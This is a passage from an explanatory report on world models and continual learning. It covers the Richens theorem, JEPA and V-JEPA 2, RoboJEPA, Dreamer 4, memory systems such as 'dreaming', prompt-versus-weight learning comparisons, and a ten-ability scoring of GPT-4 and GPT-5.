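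The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, the robot might push the cup gently ten times, returning it to the start after each push. It can aim for "the cup moves more than $r$ times" or "the cup moves at most $r$ times". At $r=8$, a perfect agent picks "more than 8", which has a 74% chance. At $r=9$ it switches to "at most 9", because all ten pushes work only 35% of the time. A switch at $r=9$ implies that a single push works with a probability between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 1,000 pushes, the range narrows to a width of about 0.001. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

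Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third premise. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem still allows an agent to be ignorant of a lot. A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the very next state doesn't need a world model, because it only has to know which action is best. A competent agent can also misjudge rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the agent with 101-step goals could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. This fits the taxi experiment, in which the network's faulty map caused trouble mainly on detours.

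The premises are also much simpler than real life. A robot that breaks a cup can't return to a state where the cup is whole, and a robot rarely knows the full state of a room. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the second problem. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

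Whether generative models are necessary depends largely on what counts as one. A table of transition probabilities is, in a broad sense, a generative model of states, because the next state can be sampled from it. But the states in the theorem are abstract labels, which an agent could learn through rewards alone without ever generating a sentence or a picture. The theorem therefore doesn't show that general AI needs a language model or a video generator.

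### One unpredictable pixel

A camera doesn't give a robot a neat list of states. It gives millions of pixels, and the obvious way to learn a world model is to predict all of them. Imagine a video of a ball rolling past a tree, where one pixel on a leaf is black (0) or white (1) at random in each frame. If the model predicts a brightness of $q$ for this pixel, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12 q^2+\tfrac12(1-q)^2$$

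This is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$, so the best prediction is grey, a colour the pixel never has. When thousands of pixels are unpredictable, the predicted leaves are a grey blur.

The blur comes from asking for a single best guess, not from generation itself. A generative model can give black and white a probability of 50% each, and every sample it draws will be sharp. But it still has to model the leaf. If 10,000 leaf pixels flicker like this, the total squared error can't fall below 2,500, while predicting a 20-pixel ball correctly reduces it by at most 20. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to video generators, which have to predict the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

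LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ uses the encoding of the current frame $x$ and the action $a$ to predict the encoding of the next frame $y$:

$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\lVert \hat y-y\rVert^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{JEPA}}=\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\rVert$$

In the pixel loss, $\hat y$ is the predicted frame, whereas the JEPA loss does not require the model to produce a frame. The encoder can keep the ball's position and leave out the leaf, which makes a perfect prediction possible.

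Unfortunately, the encoder can also drop the ball. If it turns every frame into the same row of zeros and the predictor always answers with zeros, the loss is exactly zero and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it:

- V-JEPA 2 computes the target $E(y)$ with a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters slowly follow the first. Training never adjusts this copy directly to make the target easier. A constant encoding would still give zero loss, but in practice training doesn't drift there.
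- *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes another standard method, a penalty called VCReg. It discourages encodings whose numbers hardly vary between frames or duplicate each other.
- Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, also train the model to work out from two successive encodings which action came between them. A constant encoding would make that impossible.

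Even without collapse, the encoder may discard important details because they are hard to predict, such as the flickering of a warning light. Liu and colleagues note that prediction alone doesn't explicitly encourage the encoder to keep what a robot needs, so they also tie the encodings to the robot's physical position and motion. This improved planning in all four of their test tasks.

Predicting encodings can also blur possible futures together. If a car ahead may turn left or right, a single predicted encoding can't represent both futures properly. *VJEPA* (2026) replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution over encodings. So far, researchers have tested this version only in theory and toy experiments, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Such a model is also generative, but it generates encodings instead of images. The dispute between LeCun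 and the builders of video generators is therefore mainly about how much detail a model should have to predict.

### MuZero and LeCun's 2022 design

DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which predates JEPA, plans without ever reconstructing its input. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. It turns the board or screen into an internal state. For each possible move, it predicts the next internal state, the reward, the value of the position and which moves look promising. Then it searches through these predictions for a good move. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *World Models* as a model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning.

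MuZero reached superhuman play without generating observations, so planning well doesn't require generating them, at least in games. It is also protected against collapse, because a constant encoding couldn't be used to predict who will win. But that protection depends on frequent, clear rewards, which most of life lacks. A JEPA can learn to predict from any video because it doesn't need rewards.

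LeCun proposed a complete design around such a model in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has six modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts where possible actions would lead |
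| Cost | Scores states by how bad they are, using a fixed part (for example, for damage) and a learned part that predicts future costs |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores current and predicted states and their costs |

For a robot to fetch a cup, the configurator would prepare perception to look for cups and set the cost to favour states in which the robot holds the cup. The actor would propose movements, the world model would predict their results, and the cost module would score them. LeCun also wants the system to predict at several levels. A high level might plan "go to the kitchen, then pick up the cup", while a low level works out the next movement of each joint.

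This design has neither a language model nor an image generator at its core. If it led to general AI, that would show that such generators aren't necessary. It is also the most detailed alternative for someone who accepts the wide reading of "not enough", that no system with a generative model at its core will be enough. Researchers have so far built only parts of the design.

### V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA

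Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, first trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of Internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the encodings of the hidden parts. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. This system, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned how the arm's actions change the scene. The robot videos were not labeled with the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

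To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the finished result. The software encodes the picture and uses the cross-entropy method to find actions whose predicted outcome has a similar encoding. The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 cm of its target. It could also pick up and place objects when given two extra pictures of intermediate stages.

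Predicting encodings is also much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. Sixteen seconds per action is still too slow for most household work.

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, presented a much larger successor from Meta. Its predictors have between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and they learned from about 15,000 hours of video of 12 kinds of robot. It needs only one picture of the final result and plans in several seconds, using multiple graphics processors. The table compares its success rates on a real robot arm with those of two vision-language-action models from Physical Intelligence:

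| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. A picture of the result contains much more information than a short instruction, and the final training data of the other two models rarely included the word "lift". Still, π0.5 was twice as good at pick-and-place, the hardest task and the one its training data covered best. RoboJEPA can't process text, so it can't follow a request such as "put the cup somewhere the baby can't reach" unless someone first provides a photo of the cup in a suitable place.

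Larger versions did better in a fairly predictable way. In a simulated kitchen, models began to control the arm's position after about $10^{20}$ training operations, and to move while holding an object after about $3\times10^{20}$. They learned to reach around an obstacle between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$, and to push an object towards a target only after about $10^{22}$. These amounts of training are small compared with those used for leading language models, so the modest success rates on the real robot don't show that the approach has reached its limit. But the prediction error is already close to the lowest that the researchers estimate is possible with their current data. They expect further progress to require more varied robot data, which is expensive to collect.

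RoboJEPA predicts several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, as a language model does with its tokens, so LeCun's objection about accumulating errors applies to it too. Among versions trained on forecasts of only two steps, smaller ones often beat larger ones at getting around the obstacle. With training on ten-step forecasts and sharper images, the larger versions did better.

A hybrid may combine the strengths of both approaches. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA world model to a vision-language-action model. On a real robot, it did better than π0 and π0.5 when objects were in unfamiliar positions, and it learned from videos of people to retry failed grasps. But it was worse than π0.5 at following instructions and tended to pick up the wrong object.

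Of LeCun's six modules, V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA have perception, a single-level world model, a simple actor and a very simple cost module, which measures the distance to the goal picture. They have no configurator and no learned cost. LeCun left Meta to develop the approach at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). So far the company is known for this funding and its aim of building world models rather than for published results, and the best public evidence for its approach still comes from Meta and university researchers.

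### Dreamer 4 and Genie 3

The Dreamer systems, mostly from Google DeepMind, use the generative approach. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. This is hard because a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools first. The researchers tested the system by stopping different training signals from shaping its representations. It depended mostly on learning to model its world, which included reconstructing the images it saw, and less on predicting rewards. Generating observations can therefore be a useful way to learn even if planning doesn't require it.

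Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave Dreamer 4 the harder task of learning from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game. It first learned to predict what happens after each mouse movement and key press. It then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally used reinforcement learning to improve its play inside its own predictions.

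In the real game, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of one-hour attempts, which no agent had done before from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, the last major step before diamonds, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for an agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images. Dreamer 4 had practiced, while the Gemma agent only imitated the recordings. But even without practice, an imitator built on Dreamer 4's world model did better than the Gemma agent, so for this task, a model trained on video of the game was a better starting point than one with much broader knowledge.

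Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the predicted world. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. But the world stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. A version of the model trained with the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings still achieved 85% of the full model's score on one measure of accuracy and all of it on another.

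Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a much wider range of worlds than Dreamer 4. According to Hafner and colleagues, models like Genie 3 still had trouble simulating the exact physics of how objects interact in 2025, and often needed many processors to run a single scene. Genie 3 also accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which isn't enough to control a robot hand or play Minecraft.

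Dreamer 4 is closer to a JEPA than the dispute suggests, because it compresses each frame and then predicts the compressed version. The main difference is that Dreamer 4 must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, whereas a JEPA's encoder may discard unpredictable details. The results for Minecraft and robot arms don't show which approach is better, because the tasks are too different. MuZero and RoboJEPA show that an agent can plan without generating observations. Nobody knows whether that remains true for general AI, since no system of either kind handles nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models do.

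### Language models and a game called FLUX

Language models also learn about the consequences of actions, because people write about them. To predict the last word of "He dropped the glass, and it shattered", a model has to connect an action with its result. Zhu points out that next-token prediction can train a model to predict the outcome of an action in one context and to choose an action in another.

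But text mostly records what people chose to do, which can mislead an agent about what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose doctors give a drug only to severely ill patients, and it raises their recovery rate from 40% to 60%. Mildly ill patients recover 90% of the time without it. If the records leave out how ill each patient was, a perfect predictor gives a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and 90% without it. An agent that relied on these predictions would withhold the drug from everyone. Models trained only on video can make the same kind of mistake. An agent can correct it by trying actions and observing the results.

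In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) invented a game called FLUX and used it to compare language models with an agent that had an explicit model of the rules. The game starts with a row of five numbers: 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns to double a number or halve it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has won after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

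A language model turned the game's written rules into a simulator, and a reinforcement learner practised in it for 30,000 games. The learner then played 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the rules and the current position as text. The learner won 79% and the language models about 11%, and the study lists the rest as invalid because of faulty moves. The language models lost track of the total, referred to numbers that had disappeared, and missed threats two turns ahead.

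The comparison is weak evidence about whether language models can be enough. All three models tested were old by May 2026, and they had no practice at a game that their opponent had played 30,000 times. The trained agent also wasn't especially strong. As the Shrinker, it lost every game to a simple hand-written program that looked only one move ahead and had no access to the simulator. Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative case study.

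The experiment also contains evidence for the other side, because a language model wrote the simulator. The language model turned a paragraph of rules into an exact world model, at least for a small game. A fairer test would let a current language model write the simulator and then use it to choose its moves.

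## Memory and learning after training

A language model that has written a simulator for a new game can save it in a file and use it again the next day. But writing the simulator doesn't change the model's parameters, or weights. Developers train a model, freeze its weights and release it, so it has to store anything it learns later outside them.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares generative models' inability to form lasting memories after training to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Someone with this condition can hold a conversation but would struggle to learn a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues include continued learning in their definition of general AI, and they scored GPT-5 at 0% for storing long-term memories. One of the livelier disputes about generative models is whether a general AI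 has to change its weights to overcome this limitation or can simply take good notes.

### Weights, context window and outside store

Suppose a customer tells an AI assistant that they now want their invoices in euros. The assistant's developers could put this fact into the weights by training the model on sentences that state it. Training spreads the fact over many parameters, and the model can then use it without looking anything up. Almost all the extra computation happens during training, since adding knowledge to the weights doesn't increase the computation needed for each answer. But training on new facts can make the model worse at recalling old ones, and it is hard to find a fact in the weights to check or delete it.

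A fact in the context window is available immediately and word for word. The model's attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones and draws on those that seem relevant. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation this takes. The fact is lost when the conversation ends, and even before then the model can fail to use it. *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, cites a finding that models of the time made the best use of information at the beginning or end of their input and often failed to use what was in the middle.

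An outside store can be a folder of notes, a database or a search index. The model or its harness writes down "invoices in euros", and a later search copies the note back into the context window. Storage is cheap and almost unlimited, but the search has to find the right note. The same essay gives the example of someone whose cable box has broken. While arranging a technician's visit, they remember that the last technician had trouble parking, so they ask their wife to take the car to work. A search for notes similar to "broken cable box" could easily miss the one about parking. Notes also go out of date, and the model has to reread a note each time it uses it, which the essay compares to having an assistant read your memories aloud to you, one word at a time.

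The context window is too small to replace the other two. An office worker who reads for three hours a day at 240 words a minute and spends two hours in conversations at 150 words a minute would go through 61,200 words a day, or about 14.7 million in a year of 240 working days. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 19.6 million tokens a year, not counting everything the worker saw or did. A million-token window would be full in about 12 working days. Attending to the whole year at once would take nearly 400 times as much attention computation as attending to a million tokens.

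But the worker forgets most of those words too. If 1% of them were worth keeping, the year's notes would take up about 196,000 tokens and fit easily in the context window. So the size of the window matters less than whether the system can tell which information it will need months later.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that simply continues training on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show this. It rates how urgent an email is by adding one weight if the email comes from a customer and another if it is an automatic reply. Both weights start at zero. In the first task, the network learns that ordinary emails from customers should score 1. In the second, it sees only automatic replies from customers, which should score 0.

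| | "Customer" weight | "Automatic reply" weight | Ordinary customer email | Customer's automatic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second task | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solution to both tasks | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

During the second task, the two weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers both by the same amount. The network then handles automatic replies correctly but scores ordinary customer emails at 0.5. It could have handled both tasks, as the last row shows, but nothing in the second task's data kept training from undoing what the network had learned from the first.

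Alternating between the two kinds of email would lead the network to the solution in the last row. This remedy, called replay, needs the old data and more computation. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers who have a lot of new data most often discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. For a large language model, each retraining may cost millions of dollars.

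### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues tested this with a long series of easy tasks of equal difficulty. In each task, a network learned from 1,200 examples to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. Old tasks never came back, so forgetting them did not lower its score.

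Accuracy often rose over the first few tasks and then fell. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the group's preprint, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network. In related experiments, many of the network's units (its artificial neurons) had stopped responding or had become near copies of each other, so the network had fewer useful units for learning new distinctions.

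The proposed cure, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training by regularly replacing a few of the least useful units with fresh random ones. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running average of its usefulness $u$:

$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights that pass it on, so a unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses it. A replaced unit gets new random input weights. Its output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disrupt what the network already does, and the algorithm won't replace it again for a set number of updates, which gives it time to become useful. Replacement is rare, and in one experiment with 512 units in a layer, it happened about once every 200 updates.

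With this change, networks stayed plastic throughout the tests. In a second experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of picture, five at a time. By the end, ordinary training left it 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed the deficit. In a third, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Under the standard algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and by 20 million it was failing every time. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it kept improving for the full 50 million steps.

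These networks are small, and Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. They also found that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so it isn't clear how soon a large model would lose plasticity. The published experiments don't establish that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can also cure catastrophic forgetting, though Sutton said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that they make it "totally curable." The picture-pair experiment never retested old tasks, and the 100-picture network kept training on the old pictures along with the new ones.

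### Networks that learn while they read

Some researchers want a network to keep learning after release by updating part of itself as it reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines ordinary attention over recent text, which serves as short-term memory, with a small network whose weights change during use. The weights change more when the new text is more surprising. Surprise is measured by the gradient, which is the direction and amount by which training would adjust the weights. Some of the surprise carries over to the text that follows. After a letter in a novel reveals a secret inheritance, for example, the next few sentences may be easy to predict but still worth remembering. Old memories gradually decay to make room for new ones.

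The Titans paper reports good results on texts of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made the results hard to reproduce.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a more direct method. Their model continues next-token training on whatever text it is reading:

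$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

After reading a stretch of text, the model adjusts its weights $W$ by a small step, with its size set by $\eta$, in the direction that would have reduced the loss $\ell_t$ on that text. In practice, it takes one step per 1,000 tokens, and attention covers only the last 8,000. The steps change only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these is paired with a fixed layer that protects older knowledge. The original training optimized the starting weights for performance after such steps rather than before them.

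At 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-parameter model predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a passkey in the text and asked for it at the end, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. A model that attended only to the last 8,000 tokens and did not update its weights scored 7%. The weight updates had captured the general character of the text but almost none of its exact details.

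Most of these systems forget what they have read when the text ends, so they are better at reading long documents than at learning a job. *ATLAS* (2025), a related design, prefers the term "test time memorization" because skills typically don't carry over once the software clears the memory.

*Nested Learning* treats fixed weights and temporary context as two extremes of update speed, since the main weights never change after training and attention changes with every token. Its design, Hope, adds parts that update at speeds in between. The faster parts adapt and forget quickly, the slower parts hold knowledge longer, and the system can partly recover what the faster parts lose. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on tasks including learning a new language and answering questions about new documents, and they call the results promising. These are proofs of concept, and it is not yet known whether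 they carry over to models as large as those companies sell.

A model can also write its own training text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage and write out its implications. They then trained the model on this text and asked it questions without showing the passage. They used reinforcement learning to reward the texts that led to better answers. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own text worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

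In a second test, the model chose how to train itself on a few examples of an ARC puzzle. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, against 20% before it had learned to choose well. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training. On the passages, the updated model still got more than half of the questions wrong, though it could have read the answers directly if the passage had been in its context window.

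### What companies have deployed

The memory systems that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 work with stored text. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving notes during conversations in April 2024, mostly when the user asked it to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reads past conversations and automatically updates the memory. The version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 is built on this process.

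Its main improvement is that it keeps memories current as time passes. A saved note that a user is in Singapore becomes false when the trip ends, and the old system might keep recommending restaurants there. Dreaming can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI reports that the new system is also better at recalling facts about the user and following preferences, such as a vegetarian diet. Users can correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but they can't see everything it remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

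Anthropic released a feature of the same name for work agents in May 2026. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the agents' notes. It can combine lessons from many agents, and developers can choose to approve each change. Coding agents often keep their notes in ordinary text files. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) points out that this makes the memory of OpenAI's Codex fairly transparent, since anyone can open and read the files. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, but this fails when someone asks about a detail the summary left out.

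Some evidence suggests that such notes improve performance at work, though much of it comes from the companies selling them. According to Anthropic, completion rates at the legal AI company Harvey rose about sixfold in tests with dreaming. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have completed at most about 17% of those tasks before, so the result is stronger evidence that dreaming can repair a poor system than that it can improve a good one. Another customer, quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost.

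In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran a more controlled test, although they too work for a company in this business, The Memory Company. Their software turns the outcome of each task into a short written rule and retrieves the rules that fit the next task. Success rates started out about the same with and without this memory, then stayed flat without it and rose with it as the rules accumulated. This happened with both Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and neither model's weights changed.

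### Prompts and weights on the same tests

Researchers usually test each kind of memory on tasks designed for it, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, nearly all with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the model's weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the version that scores best, while ACE edits a playbook of advice. Among the methods that change the weights, SDFT trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its earlier version, and GRPO is the reward-based training method used for DeepSeek-R1.

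| Test | Rewriting the prompt | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learn tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three |
| Learn facts that changed on Wikipedia and keep the rest | GEPA learned the most changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15; GRPO learned some changed facts without such a loss |
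| Predict share prices from company reports, year by year | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |

The prompt methods learned quickly but also forgot quickly, so forgetting isn't limited to methods that update weights. SDFT did well when the model had to accumulate knowledge but badly when it had to replace some, because keeping the model close to its earlier version also preserved outdated information. The paper calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing". No method did well on everything, and the share-price result is weak evidence for any of them because few later years remained by the time SDFT reached 62%.

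The tests also put notes at some disadvantage. GEPA works with a single block of instructions, and its score on the Wikipedia test depended only on the changed facts, so preserving the others did not raise its score. With a folder of dated notes, a system could add the biology lessons without changing the finance ones. The paper warns that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might give different results.

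A further test used chains of tasks in an email program, where each step depends on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. With a playbook, a model with 32 billion parameters completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Changing the weights helped a smaller model more. Qwen3-8B completed none of these chains at first, but 40.0% after training on successful runs by a stronger agent. It completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differed and only the smaller one had a stronger agent to copy.

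*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a setting where an agent meets each situation only once. Updating the weights prepared the agent better for later situations than keeping its experience in the context window, and it caused less forgetting. This result depended on replay, in which the system stores past attempts and trains on them several times. The evaluation used only one adversarial task, so it doesn't show that updating the weights usually works better.

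### Must a general AI change its weights?

Sutton sees no real distinction between learning and continual learning. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital's podcast, and he finds it odd that the AI field needs a special term. He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, base this on the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They argue that whatever an agent has learned is therefore only an approximation, which it must keep correcting. The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) makes a similar case against training an agent and then freezing it, which it argues only delays the problem. It points out that many agents keep receiving feedback after release. A coding assistant, for example, can record which of its suggestions programmers accept.

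The technology analyst Ben Thompson defines AGI as "AI that learns continuously" and says that current language models don't qualify. Reece, who quotes him, accepts the definition but replies that the models' memory is now "almost indistinguishable from learning". Reece's folder of Codex memories holds 7 megabytes of small text files. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.75 million tokens, so the agent can't read all of it before each task, and how much it seems to know depends on whether it finds the right file.

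The big world hypothesis supports constant updating, but it doesn't specify where the updates must be stored. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning after release if it lastingly stores new information, in its weights or elsewhere, and that information affects its later behaviour. By that standard, an agent with a notes folder already learns continually, and the dispute is about how much it can learn that way.

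The case for changing a model's weights is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. A radiologist who has examined 10,000 scans could write down much of what she knows, but a student who read her notes would not become as good at spotting tumours. Notes suit facts, procedures and preferences, and an agent can also save a program, which preserves some skills exactly. But a paragraph of advice or a short program may not be enough if the agent has to recognise the sound of a machine that is about to fail.

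Defenders of notes can answer that a large model already has many skills, so a note often only has to tell it which ones to use. Similarly, an experienced accountant who joins a new company mostly needs to learn its rules and customers. This reply works less well for a profession that didn't exist when training ended.

Changing the weights also creates a practical problem largely unrelated to computing power. Before a company relies on a model, people test it, look for ways to misuse it and sometimes certify it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model learn is that it invalidates these checks, which all apply to one particular set of weights. It proposes restricting the updates so that the released file stays the same. A company can inspect or delete a bad note far more easily than a bad change to billions of parameters, so companies may prefer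 notes even if weights can hold more.

Memory is some of the best evidence for the middle reading of "not enough", that a model still needs outside parts after reward training. Such a model, run with only a token-sampling loop, loses everything new when its context window fills or closes. Notes, a search tool and a procedure that updates the weights after release are all outside parts. None of this supports the wide reading, because the test-time training systems, self-editing systems and note-keeping agents are all still language models.

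To compare learning through notes with learning through weight updates, researchers could give copies of one strong model the same job for several months. The job would involve facts and software that are newer than the model's training, along with a skill that people find hard to describe, such as recognising a failing machine by its sound. One copy would keep notes with its weights fixed, another would update its weights and keep no notes, a third would do both, and a fourth neither. All would get the same feedback and the same total computing budget, including the computing used to reread notes.

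Each month, the researchers would test every copy on old tasks, current tasks and related tasks it had not yet seen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines suitable measures. Backward transfer is the average change in scores on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence. Forward transfer is how much earlier learning helps with a task before the model has trained on it.

If the copy with notes kept pace on everything, including the machine sounds, a general AI would not need to change its weights. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the copy with changing weights kept improving, Sutton would be right, at least about that kind of skill. The trial's length matters as much as its design. Each stage of the domain test in the 2026 comparison had 500 training examples, which an office worker might get through in a few weeks.

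## Scoring AI against lists of human abilities, and asking experts

The best-known attempt to measure how close an AI system is to general intelligence scores it on ten abilities, including reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory storage. This puts many of the supposedly missing parts on one scale. GPT-5 scored 0% on long-term memory storage. Researchers have also asked each other whether current methods will be enough, and some have made forecasts that others can check.

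### Ten abilities with ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

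Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities and give ten points to each of ten others. They describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed test, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. These were their own scores in October 2025:

| Ability | What the system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know common facts about the world, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
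| Reading and writing | Understand, write and correct text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of text, sounds and images during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learn new information and keep it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
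| Visual processing | Interpret and produce images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognise and produce speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The tasks are often easy for people. In one memory task, the system is shown a picture of someone it "met" yesterday and asked for her name. In a retrieval task, it is asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and should answer that he never fought there. Neither model got any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts of this kind.

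GPT-5 lost 43 points in all. Its zero for memory storage accounts for 10 of them, less than a quarter. Speed accounts for another 7, and working memory, memory retrieval and vision account for 6 each.

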